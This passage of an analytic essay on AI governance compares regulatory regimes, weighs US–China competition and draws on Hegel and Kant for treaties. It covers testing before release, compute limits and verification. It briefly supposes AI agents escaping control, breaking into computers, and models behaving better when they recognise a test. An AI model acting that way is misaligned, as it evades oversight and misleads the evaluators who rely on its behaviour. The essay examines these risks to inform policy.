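| Can an outside body correct or halt a system? | Strong | Adequate | Failing | Strained |
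| Can affected people contest decisions? | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Do decisions happen at the right level? | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| Would it survive a shock? | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

Voluntary commitments do worst by a wide margin. Rost cites Anthropic's revision of its safety policy in May 2025, when no outside body could object or demand reasons. The European law does worse than its democratic origins might suggest, partly because private standards bodies turn words like "fairness" into technical rules that no voter has approved.

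These are one person's judgements, as Rost stresses, and the ratings for Europe predate the enforcement powers of August 2026. The comparison also can't show whether voluntary commitments fail because frontier models are hard to oversee or because companies designed the commitments to be weak. The FDA's good ratings favour the second explanation, but only to a degree, because the agency hasn't yet authorised any device that uses generative AI.

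Rost finds that the power to correct or halt a system depends mainly on how well people design the institution. Justifying decisions to the public, and letting affected people contest them, may get harder as models become more capable, because people can't easily challenge things they don't understand. A government might therefore become quite good at stopping developers but remain poor at explaining to citizens why it stopped them or chose not to.

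### The argument that law protects the powerful

The legal theorist Scott Veitch thinks that faith in regulation rests on a mistake about what law does. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) argues that modern law often organises impunity by authorising people to cause harm without answering for it. Until the 1990s, for example, English law didn't treat a husband's rape of his wife as a crime, although England had courts, elections and a tradition of the rule of law. Veitch argues that technology companies now use the law in a similar way, by investing early, operating in its gaps, and taking the profits while others bear the losses. Even the EU's AI Act excludes military and national security uses.

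Veitch then makes the stronger claim that autonomous AI is escaping the law altogether. A court can threaten a person or a company with punishment, but Veitch argues that applying law to an AI agent would be futile because it doesn't fear prison and can copy itself across borders. Veitch thinks that democracies can't solve this because their constitutions protect private property from voters, and that authoritarian states can't either because an AI agent feels neither loyalty to a party nor fear of its police.

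The horse is a poor example for Veitch's claim. The law doesn't address horses, but if one tramples a neighbour's crops, its owner may have to pay. Similarly, Bonta has sued the two organisations he holds responsible for the 700 agents, not the agents themselves. Veitch's claim would be more convincing for an agent that had no owner or whose owner nobody could find. Such cases may arise, but they haven't been the norm.

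The marital rape example also supports the opposing argument, since judges and then Parliament changed that law. Veitch answers that using law to protect citizens from AI's unaccountable power would mean giving up basic elements of modern law, such as property, rights and individual legal personality. But legislatures have considerably restricted factory owners, banks and drug companies without abolishing any of those elements.

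Veitch's argument about impunity is stronger. A developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework, change it later, and still cause harm that the framework did not cover. Its compliance would make it look more responsible than it was.

### Where this leaves each camp

Believers in public authority conclude that governments can stand above the companies but haven't yet equipped themselves to do it. They would give the AI Office more staff, give an American agency the power to block a model, and write rules for the state's own use of AI. They aren't much troubled that today's regulators are weak, because food and drug inspectors were once weak too.

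People who fear regulatory capture conclude that a company would gain more by controlling a stronger regulator. Since the Pentagon case, they can also argue that officials may use such powers against their own critics. Some would rather rely on competition and ordinary lawsuits, which is reasonable while accidents are small but would be a poor choice if a single accident could cause more damage than any company could pay for.

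Veitch concludes that people need to imagine new institutions, but doesn't say what they would look like.

Believers in institutional design argue more narrowly against relying on any one authority, and the evidence supports this view best. When Congress did nothing, California and New York legislated. When the frontier AI laws didn't fit the break-in, an attorney general used an older law, and when the Pentagon punished a company, the company could go to court. None of these checks worked especially well, but a developer or official who wanted to escape them all would have had to capture several bodies that answer to different voters. A federal law that overrode state laws before there was a working federal regulator would remove some of that protection.

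## Whether any order can reach developers in rival states

Congress, US states and the European Commission can bind developers that work or sell in their territory, but none of them can order a laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou to slow down. Any developer that dislikes a rule can therefore argue that obeying it would help foreign rivals that don't have to.

### The argument from China

Even if American developers are as public-spirited as they say, and Congress passes an excellent law that slows them down, the most capable models might then come from companies that answer to the Chinese Communist Party. Americans would have given up their lead and still be in danger, since an AI agent that escapes in Shenzhen can reach their computers as easily as one that escapes in San Francisco. Amodei rejects a pause partly for this reason, writing that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build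 AI first.

In late 2026, American AI developers are still only months ahead of Chinese ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Epoch AI, a research group that compares models' test results, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

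Open-weight models make even that lead less reliable. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download, and it roughly matched a reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. If an American agency blocks a dangerous model, people who want one can probably soon download something nearly as capable.

This argument is strong against a long slowdown but weak against audits, incident reports and short tests. If American developers worked at half speed while Chinese developers kept their current pace, a six-month American lead would be gone in a year. It might last somewhat longer, because the companies behind learn a good deal from the company in front. But a 30-day test before each release would shorten the lead by only about a month in total, as long as developers kept working on the next model during the test.

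Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States, and with more reason, because their companies are behind. Yet China has bound its developers since 2023 by requiring them to pass a security assessment and register before offering most chatbots to the public. The rules are largely about political content, such as answers about Tiananmen Square, but the government could use the same power to hold back a chatbot over its answers about anthrax. So developers in both countries are already subject to a government, but no authority stands above the two governments.

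### Treaties without a judge

*Pacing the Frontier* says that countries, as well as companies, are under pressure not to slow down alone. If Washington and Beijing each bound their own developers, each government would wonder whether the other would cheat, as the developers had wondered about each other.

Hegel thought that states could never fully escape this position. In paragraphs 330 to 334 of the *Philosophy of Right*, he compares treaties to contracts and holds that states ought to keep them. But each state remains above its agreements, because "there is no Praetor to judge between states". (A praetor was the Roman official in charge of the courts.) An arbitrator can help only while both sides want one. No one can settle in advance what counts as a breach, since a state may decide that its honour is at stake in the smallest matter. In paragraph 335 Hegel adds that states act on guesses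 about what others intend, without waiting for an injury. A rival's unexplained data centre would prompt many such guesses.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's bases. Years later, the United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, no court could settle the dispute, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. On Hegel's account, this was likely to happen eventually. But the treaty had lasted 31 years and had already eliminated the missiles.

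In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argues that the only rational way for states to end the threat of war is to submit to common laws, as individuals do. That would eventually mean a single state containing every nation. But states don't want this, and Kant doubts that anyone may force them into it. People may compel one another to live under a common law, but a state already has laws at home, so other states have no right to compel it in the same way.

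Kant therefore settles for a league that states join freely to prevent war, without accepting common laws or a power to enforce them. He calls it a "negative surrogate" for a world republic and admits that hostility could break out again at any time. He hopes that one powerful and enlightened republic will form the centre of the league and that other states will gradually join.

Hegel's view implies that an AI agreement will last only while each government thinks it serves its own country, so negotiators should choose terms that each will still want in ten years. Kant's view implies that a few willing states should start and let others join later. Neither view entitles a coalition to impose its rules on China just because the rules are good, and neither offers a way to bind a great power as a court binds a company.

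### A ban on the most dangerous uses

ABC News reports that Amodei's September essay ranked possible agreements with authoritarian governments by how hard they would be to reach. The easiest is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons or letting users make them.

Mutual advantage could probably sustain much of this. A government has a strong reason to stop its own developers from helping terrorists start a plague, whatever other governments do, because germs cross borders. It gives up almost nothing by doing so, and it gains when other governments do the same. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping set a modest precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side can check on the other, but neither has much to gain by handing the decision to a machine.

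Each government could check the other's public chatbots by asking them dangerous questions. Open-weight models are harder to check because users can remove their safeguards with a little extra training, so inspectors would have to establish that the models lacked the dangerous knowledge. A ban that covered only hosted chatbots would therefore miss the models that terrorists would find most useful.

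Nobody could easily check whether governments were secretly breaking a ban on AI-designed weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, has the same weakness. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then built the largest germ-weapons programme in history.

### Testing before release

As a next step, Amodei proposes that rival countries test models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body. Inspectors would have to confirm that the model a company released was the one they had tested, and that recognising the test hadn't made it behave better.

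Civil aviation suggests how rules might reach developers in rival states. A United Nations agency sets standards, each country certifies its own airlines, and countries can bar airlines from countries whose oversight they consider too weak. Airlines want to fly abroad, so most governments have a reason to inspect them properly. Countries could use market access the same way for AI. The European Union already applies its AI Act to foreign companies that sell there, and Hassabis's proposed standards body would eventually test foreign models before Americans could use them.

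Mutual advantage might be enough for commercial products. It is less likely to work for open-weight models, which don't pass through customs, and would hardly work at all for models that armies and intelligence agencies use. A test of how well a model breaks into computers also measures how good a weapon it is, and neither the US nor China will want the other to see the results.

### A speed limit on self-improving AI

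The hardest of Amodei's proposals is a limit on how fast AI systems may develop better versions of themselves. ABC News quotes Amodei as arguing that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and might make everyone much safer. He compares the limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

A limit on the speed of AI development would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could photograph each other's silos by satellite, so neither had to let inspectors in. Satellites can also find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. To check that, inspectors would need something like the access that METR has at Anthropic. It is hard to imagine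 China letting American evaluators work inside DeepSeek, or the United States letting Chinese evaluators work inside an American developer.

Countries also gain more by cheating when unrestrained AI research would be faster, so a limit is harder to keep when it is more needed. Suppose unrestrained research would make ten months of progress at today's pace every month, and two countries agree to limit it to two. A country that cheated for four months before anyone noticed would make 40 months of progress instead of eight, which would put it 32 months ahead. If unrestrained research ran at only three times today's pace, the same cheating would put it four months ahead.

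If inspectors detected a violation within a month, the 32-month lead would shrink to eight months. But mutual advantage alone probably couldn't sustain a speed limit unless both governments feared losing control of AI more than they feared losing the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, this means their enmity would have to be low.

Anthropic has begun a small version of this on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. A six-week delay by every American developer would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead.

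In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls Anthropic's 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that self-improvement, once under way, might take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. The waiting periods would then add at most 84 days, while a 90-day rule would add up to about a year and a half. Anthropic calls its rule an experiment and a small first step, and it is more useful for testing whether evaluators can check compliance with such a rule than for slowing development.

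### What the G7 discussed

Developers had already taken their ideas about international rules to heads of government. On 17 June 2026, about a dozen technology executives had lunch with G7 leaders at their summit in Évian-les-Bains. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports, citing people who knew about the talks, that Amodei and Hassabis proposed a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards. Amodei wanted its members to share structured access to frontier models and to trade in chips and critical components without China. Altman proposed an international forum that would set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks.

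Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, but the lunch produced no binding commitments. The United States was also an awkward choice of leader. Five days before the lunch, it had imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic had switched them off worldwide to comply. Allies who joined the coalition might reasonably worry that Washington would use export controls against them in a trade dispute.

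Amodei's coalition looks a little like Kant's league, in that both have a powerful republic at the centre. Hegel objects to such leagues in the lecture notes attached to paragraph 324, where he argues that a group of states that forms a family "must engender an opposite and create an enemy". That is too sweeping, since the Universal Postal Union has had no enemy since its founding in 1874. But the claim does fit a coalition that denies chips to China, because such a coalition treats China as an opponent from the start.

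Amodei still wants both export controls and an agreement with China. Export controls may lengthen the American lead, which would give American developers more time to be careful, and Washington could offer to ease the controls in a negotiation. But they also give China a reason to make its own chips, which outsiders would find harder to track. This is a serious drawback if a future treaty has to rely on counting chips.

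### A draft treaty to stop short of superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, perhaps for decades. Superintelligence means AI much better than humans at every mental task, and the institute, a non-profit, believes it would probably kill everyone if companies built it with today's methods. An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first.

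The agreement would limit how much computing anyone could use to train a model. It would also forbid large groups of AI chips outside monitored buildings. The cut-off is the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The last column below assumes that the chips run at about half their theoretical speed.

| Computing operations used in training | Rule | Time that 16 H100s would need |
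|---|---|---|
| Under 10^22 | No permission needed | Up to two weeks |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | Two weeks to four years |
| Over 10^24 | Banned | More than four years |

The ban limits training compute to a tenth of the threshold in Anthropic's proposed testing law. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that limit.

Verification relies on hardware because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use and informers, and officials would track new ones from the factory. At first, inspectors would need continual physical access to check whether the chips were running old models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this checking. The United States and China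 could each verify the other's compliance independently, so neither would have to trust a global agency.

Limits on chips wouldn't be enough, because programmers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 operations to train would need only 10^22 in about four years, and anybody could then train it without permission. If the factor were six, the same drop would take about two and a half years. The agreement would therefore also ban some AI research, and officials would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do that research. Countries that refused to join would face export controls, then sanctions, and possibly stronger action to disrupt their projects.

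Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also acknowledge that inspections could leak secrets and that governments could abuse their new powers to track researchers and control computing. The reply to this last worry is that a race to superintelligence could leave a handful of people in control of everything, which would be worse. That may be so, but a Chinese researcher whom the police wrongly suspected of doing banned mathematical research would have little protection.

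The plan also depends on halting progress before AI can automate AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people use models as well as how companies train them. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). Writing code is only part of research, but AI is much closer to automating AI research than it was when Scher and colleagues wrote.

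The agreement would bind companies tightly, since a developer that broke it could lose its chips. It would bind the two governments less tightly, because each would judge the other's compliance for itself and could leave if it decided that the other was cheating or that it could win the race. Countries with no seat on the council would have to obey rules that two foreign powers had written, which is the kind of compulsion that Kant thought states had no right to use. Some of those countries might still prefer the agreement to an uncontrolled race.

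Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for a treaty doesn't exist, and suggest starting with confidence-building measures. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen published a plan in July 2026 that also calls for a deal between the major powers. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes their aim as spreading the arrival of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one year.

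### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The White House wants to talk to China about accidents without giving up its lead. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the administration took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, which Amodei applauded. But that same month Treasury Secretary Bessent ruled out a pause, saying China wouldn't join one.

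In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation and warned that AI could end up controlled by a few countries and companies. Xi promoted the idea again that November. China presents the organisation as a way to share AI with poorer countries and agree on common rules. It would also give China a leading role, much as Amodei's coalition would for the United States. Neither government has publicly offered to limit the speed of its own developers if the other does the same.

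A hotline between Washington and Beijing would do little to restrain anyone, but it could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If a swarm of agents like OpenAI's broke into Chinese hospitals, Beijing would need to hear quickly that nobody in Washington had sent it. Both governments would want the hotline to work even if they trusted each other in nothing else, so mutual advantage should be enough to keep it open.

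### Too many declarations

Governments have issued many international statements about AI. Twenty-eight governments, including China's, signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi each produced their own text, and the United Nations set up a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. These could be seen as steps towards a treaty.

Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, argues that declarations may lead away from a binding order. Each new declaration with nothing behind it makes the others worth less, as happens when a government prints unbacked banknotes. Unlike the villagers in Aesop's fable, who stop listening because there was no wolf, people are warned of a real danger but learn that nobody acts on the warning. Companies can sign every declaration without giving anything up, while the public assumes that someone is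 in charge and stops pressing for laws.

Floridi doesn't condemn every non-binding text, since some, like the early data protection guidelines, prepared the way for law. He looks for four signs that a text might do so: a review or expiry date, a timetable for a binding agreement, duties for named parties, and some monitoring or reporting. He judges that the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits were all mostly substitutes for law.

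This is probably too harsh on Seoul. Most of the companies that signed commitments there have published the safety frameworks they promised, and California now requires large developers to follow theirs. It is also hard to show that declarations cause the lack of binding rules. Governments may issue declarations because they disagree too deeply to accept anything firmer, and would have no treaty even without the declarations. Floridi accepts that disagreement between the great powers limits what better institutions can do, and concludes that rivals should aim for narrow agreements on catastrophic risks.

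The incident hotline is narrow enough to qualify. It could show two of Floridi's four signs if the two governments named the offices responsible and listed the kinds of incident each must report.
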